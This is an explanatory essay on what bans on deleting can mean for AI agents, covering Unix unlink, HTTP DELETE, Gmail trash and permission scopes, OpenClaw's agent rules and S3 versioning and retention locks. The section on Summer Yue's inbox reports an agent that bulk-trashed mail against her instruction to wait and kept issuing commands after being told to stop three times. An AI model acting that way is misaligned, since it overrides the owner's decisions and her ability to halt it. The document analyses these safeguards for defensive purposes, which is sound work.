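# Rules against deleting for AI agents: trash folders, versioning, backups and unrecoverable loss

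## What a ban on deleting may be meant to protect

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software. It may sort mail, run commands, edit files or manage a company's cloud services. People who give an agent this kind of access often add a rule against deleting. Some delete operations hide an item but keep its content, some destroy the content, and a few also destroy the backups.

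An agent might work in one person's mailbox, file system and cloud account under the instruction "do not delete anything". In a typical mailbox, the delete button moves a message to a trash folder, and the owner can move it back for some weeks. This is a soft delete, which hides or sets aside an item but keeps its content so that someone can restore it. The recovery window is the time between a soft delete and the moment the system destroys the content, which in this case is the weeks the message stays in the trash.

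On Unix-like systems such as Linux and macOS, the command `rm` removes a file from its directory immediately, without moving it to a trash folder, and no corresponding command restores it. This is permanent deletion, which means the system's ordinary users cannot restore the content.

In the cloud account, the effect of deleting depends on the settings and on what is deleted. Deleting a stored file may only add a delete marker, an empty placeholder that makes the file look deleted while its earlier versions remain. Deleting a database may destroy it permanently unless a backup survives. A backup is a separate copy that someone can use to restore the data as it stood when the copy was made. Whether one survived was the pressing question when an agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS on the hosting platform Railway. The same rule therefore forbids both minor tidying that one click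 can reverse and deletions that would permanently destroy a business's records.

### Names and data

Part of the difference comes from how computers store data. Unix file systems store a file's name separately from its content. A directory is a list of names that point to files, and one file may have several names, or "links". When a user runs `rm`, the command calls a system function named `unlink`, which the Linux manual's *unlink(2)* page summarizes as "delete a name and possibly the file it refers to".

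The Open Group's *unlink* specifies the POSIX function for deleting files on Unix-like systems. The call removes one of a file's names and lowers its link count by one. The system frees the space only when the count reaches zero and no running program has the file open. If a program is still reading the file when its last name is removed, the name disappears immediately but the content stays until the program closes the file.

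Sample code in the specification shows that you can't always tell from an `unlink` call alone whether content will be lost. The code replaces a system's password file, `/etc/passwd`, with a new one stored temporarily as `/etc/ptmp`. It first unlinks `/etc/opasswd`, the copy saved last time. Next it gives the current password file the second name `/etc/opasswd` and unlinks the name `/etc/passwd`. Then it gives the new file the name `/etc/passwd` and unlinks `/etc/ptmp`. Of the three `unlink` calls, only the first can destroy content. The other two complete renames by removing one name from a file that still has another, but a strict ban on unlinking would block them too, so an agent under that ban could not run the routine.

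Even after a file's last name is removed, its data may remain, because the system marks the space as free for reuse and does not necessarily wipe it. Manuals for `rm` differ on how likely recovery is. The online manual for GNU `rm`, the version on most Linux systems, warns that it is "usually possible" to recover the contents of a removed file, and it refers anyone who wants more assurance that the contents are unrecoverable to `shred`. The Linux manual's *rm(1)* page of April 2026 is more guarded, saying that a user with "sufficient expertise and/or time" might recover some of the contents.

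Thomas (2010), in *Suggestion for rm(1)*, wrote that the more confident version is meant for people who want their data gone, but "may falsely reassure" people who want it back. Later in the same mailing-list thread, he said he thought users needed to hear both that the data is most probably still there after `rm` and that getting it back is probably quite a bit of work. Proulx (2018), discussing an FAQ entry on the subject, recalled that he had at first told readers their files were gone, but softened this after others objected. He thought the chance of recovery depended on the file system. He had little hope for the journaling file systems that became common with ext3, which he believed zero out the data, and more for an old-fashioned FAT file system on an SD card.

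After `rm` removes a file's last hard link, an ordinary user can't get the file back, but a specialist who has the disk sometimes can. A claim that something is "unrecoverable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who can't recover it.

The web has the same split between name and data. Browsers and other programs use the HTTP protocol to send requests to servers, and many cloud services take their commands through it. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the standard also known as RFC 9110, defines HTTP's DELETE method as a request that the server "remove the association between the target resource and its current functionality". It likens DELETE to `rm`. The method operates on the server's "URI mapping", the link between a web address and whatever the address leads to, and carries no "expectation that the previously associated information be deleted". Under the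 standard, whoever built the server decides whether it destroys the stored content and whether it reclaims the space.

The server's reply does not help much either. Under the standard, code 204 means that the server has carried out the request, and code 202 that it probably will. Neither code shows whether the content still exists. Fielding and several others were more open about this in an earlier version of the standard, *Hypertext Transfer Protocol*, which let a server report success if it intended to delete the resource "or move it to an inaccessible location". When a correspondent asked whether DELETE should be understood as clearing a mapping, Fielding (2002) agreed, and added that clearing the mapping and deleting the resource mean the same thing at the interface. That is reasonable for a protocol, but an agent usually sees only the interface and so cannot tell whether a file has been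 destroyed or just moved out of reach.

PUT raises the opposite problem, since an agent can obey the wording of a ban on deleting and still destroy a document by saving over it. A PUT request replaces whatever is stored at an address with new content. Fielding and colleagues do not define what happens to the old content. They mention a server on which a PUT to the address of "the current version" also creates a new version with its own address, so the history stays available. On a server that keeps no earlier versions, the old text is lost.

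### Four things worth protecting

If the word "delete" does not determine what happens to the data, we have to ask what the person who wrote "do not delete anything" was worried about. There are at least four possible worries, and an action can raise one without raising the others.

Most obviously, a ban on deleting may be meant to keep content such as letters, photographs or customer records in a form the owner can access. A deletion defeats this purpose only if the owner can't get the exact content back.

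A ban on deleting may also be meant to protect uninterrupted access. If a shop's product database disappears at noon and is restored at six, the shop has all its data but has lost an afternoon's sales. Restoring the database sooner would shorten the outage, but it wouldn't recover the sales already lost. A smaller loss of access can happen on Unix when a file is deleted while a program has it open. The content still exists and that program can keep using it, but anyone else who looks for the file by name finds nothing.

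A ban on deleting may also protect the owner's right to decide what is deleted. If an agent moves all of a woman's correspondence with her late father to the trash, she might well object even though every message can be restored, because the decision was hers to make. Unix permissions offer an example of protecting this interest separately from recoverability. Under the POSIX rules, removing a file's name from a directory requires permission to write to that directory, so one user may be able to remove another user's files from a shared directory. An administrator can set a flag on the directory that limits removal to the file's owner, the directory's owner and privileged accounts. The flag restricts who can remove a file without making removed files any easier to recover.

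Finally, a ban on deleting may protect the record of what happened. A customer's message, for example, is evidence that the customer complained on a certain day. If an agent deletes the message and a colleague later pastes the text back in from a copy, the restored text is weaker evidence than the original. A deletion can also leave little trace. After a successful `unlink`, POSIX requires the system to update the directory's timestamps, which shows that something in the directory changed but not what.

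Of the four interests, only the interest in content depends solely on whether what was deleted can be recovered. People may care about all four, and a short instruction gives little clue to how much each one matters. An agent that moves everything in an inbox to the trash has kept the content safe but overridden the owner's choice. Whether it broke the ban depends on what the ban was for, and on whether a rule's purpose should count at all when its words seem clear.

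### The truck in the park

Legal philosophers have argued over that question since the 1950s. Their stock example is a rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a public park, which Hart (1958) imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart argued that a general word has "a core of settled meaning", the standard instances that nobody doubts, and around it "a penumbra of debatable cases". Deduction cannot settle the debatable cases, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding whether a toy car, for example, is a vehicle for the purpose of the rule, with all the practical consequences.

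Lon Fuller, replying in the same journal, challenged Hart's view that language is enough to settle the cases at a rule's core. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, retells Fuller's example of a truck "in perfect working order" that stands in the park as a war memorial. In ordinary talk a truck is plainly a vehicle, but Fuller did not find it obvious that the rule excluded this one, or even that it counted as a vehicle in the context of such a rule. To decide, one had to ask what the rule was for. Schauer points out that Hart could have accepted one more borderline case, but the truck threatened his view because it seemed to lie in the core. Fuller took Hart to be offering a general theory that interpreting a rule is commonly a matter of settling what its individual words mean, and he thought nobody had stated that theory so uncompromisingly before.

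"Delete" also has a core, which includes destroying the only copy of a file. Moving a message to the trash is in the penumbra, as is cancelling an account whose data will expire in a month. The password routine above is a good counterpart to the truck. Almost anyone would call unlinking the name `/etc/passwd` a deletion, yet the content remains intact under another name. Conversely, overwriting a file with PUT may destroy the content completely, though hardly anyone would call it deleting.

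Reading the rule by its purpose gives the right answer in both cases, if the purpose was to keep the content. But the reader must know the purpose, and the four interests can require different treatment of the same trash folder. Hart also pointed out that when the words of a rule don't settle a case, the responsibility for settling it falls on whoever applies the rule. Here that is the agent, partway through a task and quite possibly unsupervised. Reading the rule by its wording leaves the agent less to decide. A simple filter can compare a command with a list of forbidden commands without any information about backups.

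### Five questions and two kinds of rule

Judging a deletion by its effect takes facts that the verb does not supply. Five questions bring them out, and they apply to a mailbox as well as to a database:

1. What does the operation remove: a name, one version among several, the only copy, or the backups too?
2. Who can restore it: the agent, the owner, an administrator, the provider's staff, a data-recovery laboratory?
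3. Until when?
4. At what cost in money, work and expertise?
5. What stays lost after restoration?

The same `rm` command can cause different losses depending on whether a backup exists. Suppose an agent runs it at five in the afternoon on a report that has only one name, on a laptop that makes a backup every midnight. The command removes that name, and the system frees the space. The owner can restore last night's copy in a few minutes, for as long as the backup program keeps it, but loses everything written since midnight. Without the backup, the owner would need a specialist, who may fail, and recovery would be possible only until the system writes something else over the space.

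Unrecoverable loss is the loss of content that a specified person cannot restore within a specified time and at a specified cost. If a report is deleted and has no backup, the loss may be unrecoverable for an owner who needs it by tomorrow morning, even if a laboratory with two weeks and a budget might be able to restore it.

The ban can be written as a verb rule, which forbids named operations ("do not delete files"), or as a loss rule, which forbids causing unrecoverable loss by any operation. "Do not delete anything" is worded as a verb rule, though the person who typed it may have meant a loss rule. Applied literally, it forbids the harmless unlinking of `/etc/passwd` and allows the fatal overwrite, whereas a loss rule allows the unlinking and forbids the overwrite. A loss rule also lets an agent move ten thousand messages to the trash, provided that the owner can restore them in time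 and at a tolerable cost. An owner who objects to the interruption, or to having the choice made for her, needs a further rule. If she writes only "do not cause unrecoverable loss", without specifying who must be able to recover the data, how soon and at what cost, the agent has to decide those things itself.

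## Trash folders: Gmail permissions and the instruction to use trash instead of rm

A deleted Gmail message normally stays in the trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. During that time, the owner can open the trash folder and move the message back. After 30 days, Gmail deletes it permanently.

The owner can also end this recovery window early. Deleting a message from the inbox is a soft delete, but the trash folder has two controls that delete permanently: a "Delete forever" button and an "Empty Trash now" link, which clears the whole folder.

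In Google Workspace, the centrally administered version of Google's services, administrators can still restore a message after the first 30 days. Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* gives them 25 more days, or 55 in all. After that, neither an administrator nor Google can restore the message. The guide is less clear about a message whose owner empties the trash early. One passage says the 25 days begin 30 days after the deletion, while another limits administrators to data that left the trash within the past 25 days. If the second is right, a message trashed on the 1st of the month and purged on the 2nd would be unrecoverable after the 27th, before the ordinary 30 days were up.

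Some organizations also have Google Vault, which keeps mail under retention rules or legal holds. Someone with Vault access can search for a message and export it, but can't restore it directly to the mailbox. The owner of a personal account has neither an administrator nor Vault, but Google does take recovery requests. It mentions them at the end of *Gmail messages are missing*, without promising that a request will succeed.

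### Two methods and two permissions

Agents often access Gmail through its API, Google's interface for programs, which has separate operations for trashing and deleting messages. `messages.trash` moves a message to the trash, `messages.untrash` takes it out again, and `messages.delete` deletes it without moving it to the trash first. Google's *Method: users.messages.delete* warns that deletion "cannot be undone" and advises developers to use `messages.trash` instead. A related method, `batchDelete`, deletes many messages in one call, according to the client documentation in Debian's *gmail_v1.users.messages.html*.

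So "delete" means something different to a person using Gmail than it does to a program. A longtime Gmail user who asks an agent to delete old newsletters probably expects them to go to the trash, as they do when the user clicks the delete button. An agent that picks the method named "delete" will permanently erase them.

Before an app can call either method, the owner has to grant it a scope, which is a named permission shown on Google's consent screen. The `gmail.modify` scope lets an app read, compose, send and trash mail, but it excludes "immediate, permanent deletion of threads and messages, bypassing the trash". Only the full-mailbox scope allows that, and Google asks developers to request it only if their app needs to delete mail this way.

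Gmail's permissions therefore separate recoverable deletion from permanent deletion, at least for messages, and Google's servers enforce this whatever the agent believes it may do. If an agent with only `gmail.modify` calls `messages.delete`, the server refuses. A written instruction to use `trash` instead of `rm` works only as long as the agent remembers, understands and follows it.

Even for messages, Gmail's permissions leave gaps. An agent with `gmail.modify` can still move an entire mailbox to the trash. Many apps also hold the full-mailbox scope, which allows permanent deletion, for reasons that have little to do with deleting. Apps need that scope to use IMAP and SMTP, the older protocols that mail programs use to read and send. EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference* explains that EmailEngine, a product that connects apps to mailboxes, requests the scope for its IMAP connection.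 An app that wants IMAP only for reading can therefore also delete messages permanently. Scopes restrict only the programs that request them, so an agent that operates Gmail in the owner's browser, logged in as the owner, can click "Empty Trash now".

### Drafts, labels and spam

Drafts are an exception. The method `drafts.delete` destroys a draft immediately and, according to Google's *Method: users.drafts.delete*, "does not simply trash it". An app can call it with `gmail.modify`, and even with `gmail.compose`, a narrower scope for managing drafts and sending mail. This is consistent with the wording of `gmail.modify`, which excludes permanent deletion only of "threads and messages", but an owner who reads that wording on a consent screen could easily suppose that the app can't permanently delete anything in the mailbox.

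Google's help pages say that owners can't recover a discarded Gmail draft, and deleted drafts are on the list of items that Workspace administrators can't restore. A draft may well be the only copy of a long letter, whereas the sender or recipient of an ordinary message often still has it. An agent can therefore do more lasting damage by deleting a few dozen old drafts than by moving thousands of messages to the trash.

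OpenWork Labs, whose software lets agents use Google accounts, has separate tools for moving messages to the trash and permanently deleting drafts. *Move a Gmail message to trash* describes a tool that needs `gmail.modify` and the user's explicit confirmation. *Permanently delete a Gmail draft* describes a tool that also needs confirmation, and warns that the draft doesn't go to the trash. Requiring confirmation in both cases protects the owner's right to decide, whether or not the deletion can be reversed, but how well it does so depends on who confirms. In the sample request for deleting a draft, the confirmation is a field, `confirm`, set to `true`, which software can fill in without asking anyone.

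Labels, Gmail's counterpart to folders, are another weak spot. Google classes the permission to see and edit them as non-sensitive, the category with the lightest checks on apps, but administrators can't restore deleted labels or their nesting. An agent that deletes the labels on ten years of correspondence destroys the way it was filed, though the messages themselves remain.

Gmail permanently deletes messages in the spam folder after 30 days, as it does with trash, but Workspace administrators can't restore messages deleted from spam. An agent that wrongly marks a customer's complaints as spam therefore puts them at greater risk of permanent loss than if it had trashed them. A rule against deleting doesn't mention spam, so the agent may not realize that marking a message as spam can lead to its deletion.

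### Trash and `rm`

On a desktop computer the trash is also a folder. When a user drags a file there, the file manager usually moves it to a special folder on the same disk and records where it came from so that they can put it back. The move changes the file's path but leaves its content in the same place on the disk, so trashing a huge video takes no longer than trashing a note and frees no space. `rm` removes the file's path without giving it a new one.

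The trash is a feature of the desktop, not the file system, so any program that deletes files directly bypasses it. Some terminal commands move files to the trash, but many Linux servers have none of these until an administrator installs one. Even then, a server may have no regular user who would look in the folder.

Trash can also fail to protect files on an ordinary office computer. Windows normally deletes files on network drives permanently instead of moving them to the Recycle Bin. The bin also has a size limit. Windows permanently deletes any file too large for it, usually after a warning, and removes the oldest items when it fills up. Windows and macOS can both delete old items automatically, typically after 30 days, if the user has turned that on. A trashed file may therefore be recoverable for a month, or for only a few hours if someone trashes many large files after it.

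Local files usually have no equivalent of `gmail.modify` either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes agents as operating on a user's machine with the user's own privileges and deciding which files to read and write. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes the agent as the developer "for as long as the session lasts". Ordinary Unix permissions couldn't let an agent trash a file without also letting it `rm` the file, because moving a file out of a directory takes the same permission as unlinking it.

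Docker's post concerns an agent that ran `rm -rf`, a command that removes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The path contained a `~`, which the shell expanded to the developer's home directory. *The blast radius principle* (2026), a blog post about commands that AI assistants write, recommends moving the target of a recursive delete somewhere recoverable, checking what moved, and only then removing it. Spelling out the path protects against typing the wrong one, but its author keeps encountering a different failure, a path that "reads correctly and resolves somewhere else". Looking in the trash would reveal that mistake while it could still be undone.

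### OpenClaw's instructions

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can work with mail, calendars and files. Users copy template files into the agent's working folder, including `AGENTS.md`, which contains standing instructions. Under the heading "Red Lines", OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* includes this instruction: "Prefer `trash` over `rm` - recoverable beats gone forever."

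The first half names two commands, as a verb rule would, and the second half gives the reason. An agent that takes the reason seriously could apply the rule to cases that involve neither command, such as saving over the only copy of a document. Fuller asked readers to reason this way about the truck in the park, but here the purpose is written beside the rule. The line is only a preference, though, so an agent that falls back on `rm` on a server with no `trash` command has arguably complied.

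OpenClaw has published two versions of a more general rule beside the trash line, "Don't run destructive commands without asking" and "Confirm destructive or irreversible actions the user didn't ask for". The first appears to be older. On 19 December 2025, when the project was still called Clawdis, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* (2025) had no trash line but had a rule against running destructive commands "unless explicitly asked". An undated early version of the file, apparently from soon afterwards, has the "without asking" rule and the first form of the trash line, "`trash` > `rm`". A longer version has the same rule with the present form of the trash line. The "destructive or irreversible" rule appears with the present form but not the first, which suggests that it came later, though the exact date of the change is unclear. OpenClaw has also published the "unless explicitly asked" wording among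 the safety defaults in its setup instructions, so users may have any of the three versions.

The new wording is broader in that it covers all actions, not just commands, and the word "irreversible" brings it closer to a rule about unrecoverable loss. But the agent must confirm "destructive *or* irreversible" actions, which includes destructive actions that can be reversed, and it is unclear from the template whether trashing a thousand messages is destructive.

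In another respect the new wording is narrower. Under the old rule, an agent told to wipe a folder arguably still had to ask first. The new template lets it do "anything the user asked for" freely and requires confirmation only for what the user didn't ask for. OpenClaw has also dropped the last line of the older list, "When in doubt, ask". This means fewer interruptions, but the rule now depends heavily on the agent having an accurate record of what the user asked for.

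### Summer Yue's inbox

An agent can lose that record. On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted on X that her OpenClaw agent had started "speedrun deleting" her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. Her actual instruction, which she gave in a later post reproduced in Willison (2026), was to check the inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to".

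Yue had run the same workflow for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, a step in which an agent's software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. Yue wrote that the agent lost her instruction during compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* says that the instruction not to act was part of the main chat, where compaction could degrade it. Yue wasn't sure this fully explained the failure. In replies quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

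Willison also describes her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. By 6:03 she had told it to stop three times, in different words, but it was still issuing commands. She then ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes there.

Most of the coverage used the word "delete", often without specifying the kind of deletion. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the researcher Kate Crawford told the audience at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that the agent had "deleted her entire inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete emails".

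The available evidence suggests that the emails went to the trash. In the screenshot, the agent searches Gmail from the command line, and a comment in one of its commands reads "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on its keep list. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that when Yue asked, the agent admitted it had bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Archiving a Gmail message only removes it from the inbox. But the comment shows what the agent meant to do, which may differ from what the command did, and the agent gave its later account just after losing track of its instructions. The published reports don't establish whether every message went to the trash or whether Yue got them back.

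There is also some doubt about whether the incident happened, since the story rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots. PC Gamer acknowledged that it might not be real and found it odd that she never sent the single word "stop", which is supposed to abort whatever OpenClaw is doing. But someone watching her mail disappear may not remember the right command, and nothing in the coverage contradicts her account.

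If the messages did go to the trash, Yue had until about 25 March to move them back. Her mailbox was personal, so she probably had no Workspace administrator who could give her another 25 days. The agent may therefore have caused no unrecoverable loss, but it still took a decision that she had expressly kept for herself. An agent could do the same while following the line about preferring `trash` to `rm`, because that line keeps content recoverable but doesn't require the user's approval. The agent later wrote itself a new rule, quoted by Windows Central: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". That rule also concerns approval, and wouldn't help her recover a message.

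A limit set by Gmail permissions would have survived the compaction. The reports don't mention which scope the agent held. With `gmail.modify`, it couldn't have permanently deleted a received message through the API, even if it had forgotten all of Yue's instructions. It could still have moved everything to the trash, as it apparently set out to do, and it could have permanently deleted her drafts.

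### Noticing in time

Gmail automatically deletes messages after 30 days in the trash, so the trash folder helps only if the owner checks it before then. Yue was watching, so she knew within minutes. If an agent runs overnight and trashes eleven messages out of ten thousand, its owner may not notice for months.

Filters make this worse because they can move incoming mail straight to the trash. An app can create them with a separate scope, `gmail.settings.basic`. If an agent makes a newsletter filter too broad, the filter will also trash other mail, and the owner will never see it arrive. The agent deletes nothing itself, but Gmail permanently deletes each message after 30 days in a folder the owner has no reason to open.

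Moving something to the trash and then emptying the trash deletes it permanently, and an agent may have an ordinary reason to do both. Trashed files still take up disk space, and trashed mail counts towards a Google account's storage limit. When that storage is full, the owner may be unable to receive new messages. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space under the rule "use the trash, never delete". It moves 20 gigabytes of old files to the trash, finds that the disk is as full as before, and empties the trash. If it takes "delete" to mean `rm`, it may treat both steps as allowed.

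Trashing and emptying can also be done by different agents. One agent might trash a folder on Monday, and another, doing routine cleaning, might empty the trash on Tuesday without knowing what is in it. The first agent's action was reversible at the time, and the second agent removed only what somebody had apparently thrown away. *The blast radius principle* describes a procedure that also ends in permanent deletion, but it puts an inspection between the two steps, without which the trash only delays the loss. A verb rule that relies on trash therefore has to name emptying as well, and whoever writes it has to decide who looks through the trash first.

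## Amazon S3: versioning, MFA delete and retention locks

Amazon S3 is the file storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Customers store files as "objects" in containers called "buckets", and each object has a name, or "key". S3 has no trash folder. Instead, a bucket's owner can turn on object versioning, which keeps earlier versions of an object when someone overwrites or deletes it. This protects more than a trash folder does, because it also preserves the old contents of overwritten files.

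Unlike Gmail's API, S3 uses one operation, `DeleteObject`, both to hide an object and to destroy it. AWS's *DeleteObject* documentation says the effect depends on the bucket's versioning setting and on whether the request includes a version ID, which identifies one stored version.

### One object in four buckets

Suppose a company keeps its accounts in an object called `accounts.csv`, and an agent sends a request to delete it without giving a version ID (a "plain delete").

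AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning* explains that versioning is off by default. A plain delete in an unversioned bucket destroys the accounts immediately. AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning* warns that S3 generally has no way to recover deleted versions, so the company needs a copy somewhere else.

A plain delete in a versioned bucket leaves the existing versions in place and adds a delete marker, which S3 treats as the current version. AWS's *Deleting Amazon S3 objects* calls this a soft delete. A program that then requests `accounts.csv` gets a 404 "Not Found" error, and ordinary listings omit the object. AWS's *Working with delete markers* describes two ways to discover that something is still there. The 404 response includes the header `x-amz-delete-marker: true`, and a list of versions shows both the marker and the versions under it. An agent that checks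 only for the 404 could easily report that the accounts were permanently deleted.

If the agent includes a version ID in the request, S3 permanently destroys that version and leaves the others alone.

Once an owner turns versioning on, they can suspend it but can never return the bucket to the unversioned state. After suspension, S3 keeps existing versions and gives newly saved objects the version ID "null". Suppose the company suspends versioning in June. The May edition of the accounts has its own ID, and the July edition has the ID "null". If the agent sends a plain delete in August, S3 replaces the null version with a marker. AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets* confirms that the null version's content is lost. The May edition survives. If somebody then removes the marker, `accounts.csv` reappears and opens normally but lacks everything entered since May, so the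 restoration looks complete to anyone who doesn't check the last entries.

Objects stored in the bucket before anyone turned on versioning also have the version ID "null". If such an object hasn't changed since, a plain delete in a suspended bucket destroys the only copy. If every version has its own ID, the same request only adds a delete marker.

AWS's documentation isn't entirely consistent about null versions. One sentence in *Troubleshooting versioning* suggests that a plain delete can remove them even from a bucket with versioning on. That sentence is probably a mistake, because the same guide also says that a plain delete can't permanently delete an object in such a bucket, and *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* says the same.

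The fourth bucket uses Object Lock, AWS's retention lock, which prevents anyone from destroying or altering stored content until a set date. Object Lock works only with versioning on. If a request to delete the locked accounts doesn't specify a version ID, S3 adds a delete marker and reports success, as in any versioned bucket. If the request specifies the locked version's ID, S3 rejects it with a 403 "Access Denied" error.

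### Two permissions that sometimes do the same thing

A plain delete requires the permission `s3:DeleteObject`, and deleting a particular version requires `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`. In a versioned bucket, an agent with only `s3:DeleteObject` can hide every object, but it can't destroy a version by deleting it.

In an unversioned bucket, the same permission lets the agent destroy everything, because every plain delete is permanent. Where versioning is suspended, it lets the agent destroy null versions. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon S3 Object Lambda* covers a companion service rather than S3 itself, but it describes `DeleteObject` as permission to remove the null version and insert a delete marker.

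An administrator can also explicitly deny a permission, which is stronger than not granting it. AWS says that S3 rejects all delete requests in an unversioned bucket if the bucket's policy explicitly denies either of the two permissions. Explicitly denying `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` across a company's buckets therefore allows only soft deletes where versioning is on and blocks all deletes where it has never been on. Leaving that permission out of the agent's grant gives the same protection in the versioned buckets but none in the unversioned ones.

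A filter that checks only operation names can't distinguish a soft delete from a permanent one. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon S3* lists three permissions under the one operation `DeleteObject`: `s3:DeleteObject`, `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` and `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention`, which overrides governance-mode retention locks. To tell the two kinds of delete apart, the filter would have to read the request's parameters and look up the bucket's versioning state.

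### Undoing a deletion by deleting

A user normally restores a soft-deleted object by deleting its delete marker. AWS's *Managing delete markers* explains that the request must include the marker's version ID. In the console, AWS's management website, the user selects the marker, clicks "Delete" and types "permanently delete" to confirm.

An agent that follows "do not delete anything" literally therefore can't make this repair, although removing the marker destroys no content and makes the accounts available again. Leaving out the version ID doesn't help, because a second plain delete adds a second marker. Similarly, an agent permitted only soft deletes can hide an object but can't remove the marker afterwards, because that requires a deletion by version ID.

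An agent can restore an old version without deleting anything. AWS's *Restoring previous versions* describes copying the old version onto the same key, which makes the copy the current version and keeps all the others. The console doesn't offer this, but an agent can do it through the command line or a programming library. The copy adds to the storage bill, because AWS charges for every version at its full size. A strict verb rule therefore leaves the agent one way to restore the accounts, if it knows about this method.

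The same guide's other way of restoring an old version is to permanently delete the current one. AWS's sample code for this, a function called `rollback_object`, deletes every version newer than the one the user wants. If somebody saved a bad edit on Monday and a colleague then added a week of good entries, rolling back to Sunday's version this way destroys those entries along with the bad edit. A loss rule would forbid that rollback unless another copy of the entries existed, but would allow the agent to remove a delete marker. A verb rule treats the two actions alike, and the console in effect does too, because it requires the same typed confirmation for both.

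The requests to remove a delete marker and to permanently delete an object's data also look nearly identical. Both are delete requests with a key and a version ID, and only the ID determines which is removed. AWS's sample function for restoring a deleted object first checks that the latest version is a delete marker. An agent that skips this check may destroy the current version of an object that nobody had deleted.

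Another AWS sample, the function `permanently_delete_object` in *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket*, can destroy more than its name suggests. It selects versions by prefix, so it matches every key that begins with the given text. If called with `reports/2025`, it would also destroy every version of `reports/2025-final.pdf`. An agent that copied this function could make a mistake much like the one in *The blast radius principle*, where a path looks right but covers something else.

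Versioning can make even `rm -rf` recoverable. S3 Files, an AWS product that lets programs use a bucket as an ordinary file system, requires versioning on the bucket. AWS's *Undoing Changes in S3 Files* gives the example of a user who runs `rm -rf` on a folder of 10,000 log files. S3 Files puts a delete marker on each file, and an AWS tool later removes all 10,000 markers, restoring the files. OpenClaw's preference for `trash` over `rm` would gain the owner little in such a bucket. S3 Files also creates delete markers when a user renames a folder, because it copies each object to a new key and marks the old one as deleted. A rule against creating delete markers would therefore forbid renaming folders.

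How soon the files can be restored depends on the bucket's inventory. AWS says its tool can reverse 10 million changes in under an hour, but the tool needs an inventory before it can start. It can start within 15 minutes if the inventory is continuously updated, but a scheduled inventory can add up to 48 hours. A company that can't operate for two days without its files may regard the delay as a serious loss even if it recovers every file.

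### What MFA delete guards

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password or access key. According to AWS's *Configuring MFA delete*, S3's MFA delete feature requires this extra proof to permanently delete an object version or change a bucket's versioning state. The request must include the serial number of an authentication device and the code it currently displays. Without the check on versioning changes, someone could suspend versioning and leave all later work exposed to plain deletes.

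AWS's *How do I turn on MFA delete for my Amazon S3 bucket?* explains that the setting allows only the root user, the identity with full control over an AWS account, to permanently delete a version, and only with the MFA device. Without the setting, anyone with the credentials of a sufficiently privileged user or role can do so, and an agent often runs with such credentials. MFA delete therefore prevents an agent with ordinary credentials from permanently deleting a version, even if it is told to or forgets an instruction not to.

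But if the root user supplies a valid code and deletes the only version of the accounts, MFA delete cannot bring them back. It only requires a person with a device to approve the deletion. Unless the agent can also read the codes, that is a stronger check than the `confirm` field in OpenWork Labs' sample request, which software can fill in. A bulk request can delete up to 1,000 objects, and AWS describes the code as a condition on the whole request, not on each deletion. An administrator who reads out a code for "the cleanup" may therefore be approving a thousand deletions without having seen the list.

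MFA delete doesn't require a code for plain deletes, so an agent without one can put a delete marker on every object in the bucket and take a website offline. The usual way to restore the files is to remove the markers. This requires a code from the root user's device, because a marker can be removed only by its version ID, and S3 requires a code for any delete request with a version ID. Copying the old versions into place also restores the files and doesn't require a code.

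### Locks that nobody can open, and locks that some people can

Object Lock uses a "write once, read many" model. Companies use it to meet legal duties to keep records, including the rules for US broker-dealers, and to protect against accidents. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, the owner can give a version a retention period, a legal hold or both. A retention period runs in either compliance or governance mode.

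In compliance mode, nobody, not even the root user, can delete or overwrite a locked version before its retention period ends, or shorten that period. The only way to destroy the version early is to delete the whole AWS account, so an agent that can't do that has no way to destroy it early.

In governance mode, users with the `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` permission can delete a locked version or shorten its retention period if their request includes a header to bypass the lock. The header is a useful second step for programs, because the author has to add it deliberately. The console, however, adds it automatically for anyone with the permission. An agent working in an administrator's browser could therefore override a lock just by following the usual steps for deleting a version, much as an agent in the owner's Gmail can click "Empty Trash now".

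A legal hold lasts until someone with the `s3:PutObjectLegalHold` permission removes it. It is independent of the retention period, and AWS's *Object Lock considerations* notes that bypassing governance mode does not lift it. An agent that can override a governance lock would therefore still need `s3:PutObjectLegalHold` to remove a legal hold. If the hold is a version's only protection, an agent with that permission and the right to delete versions can remove the hold with one request and permanently delete the version with a second.

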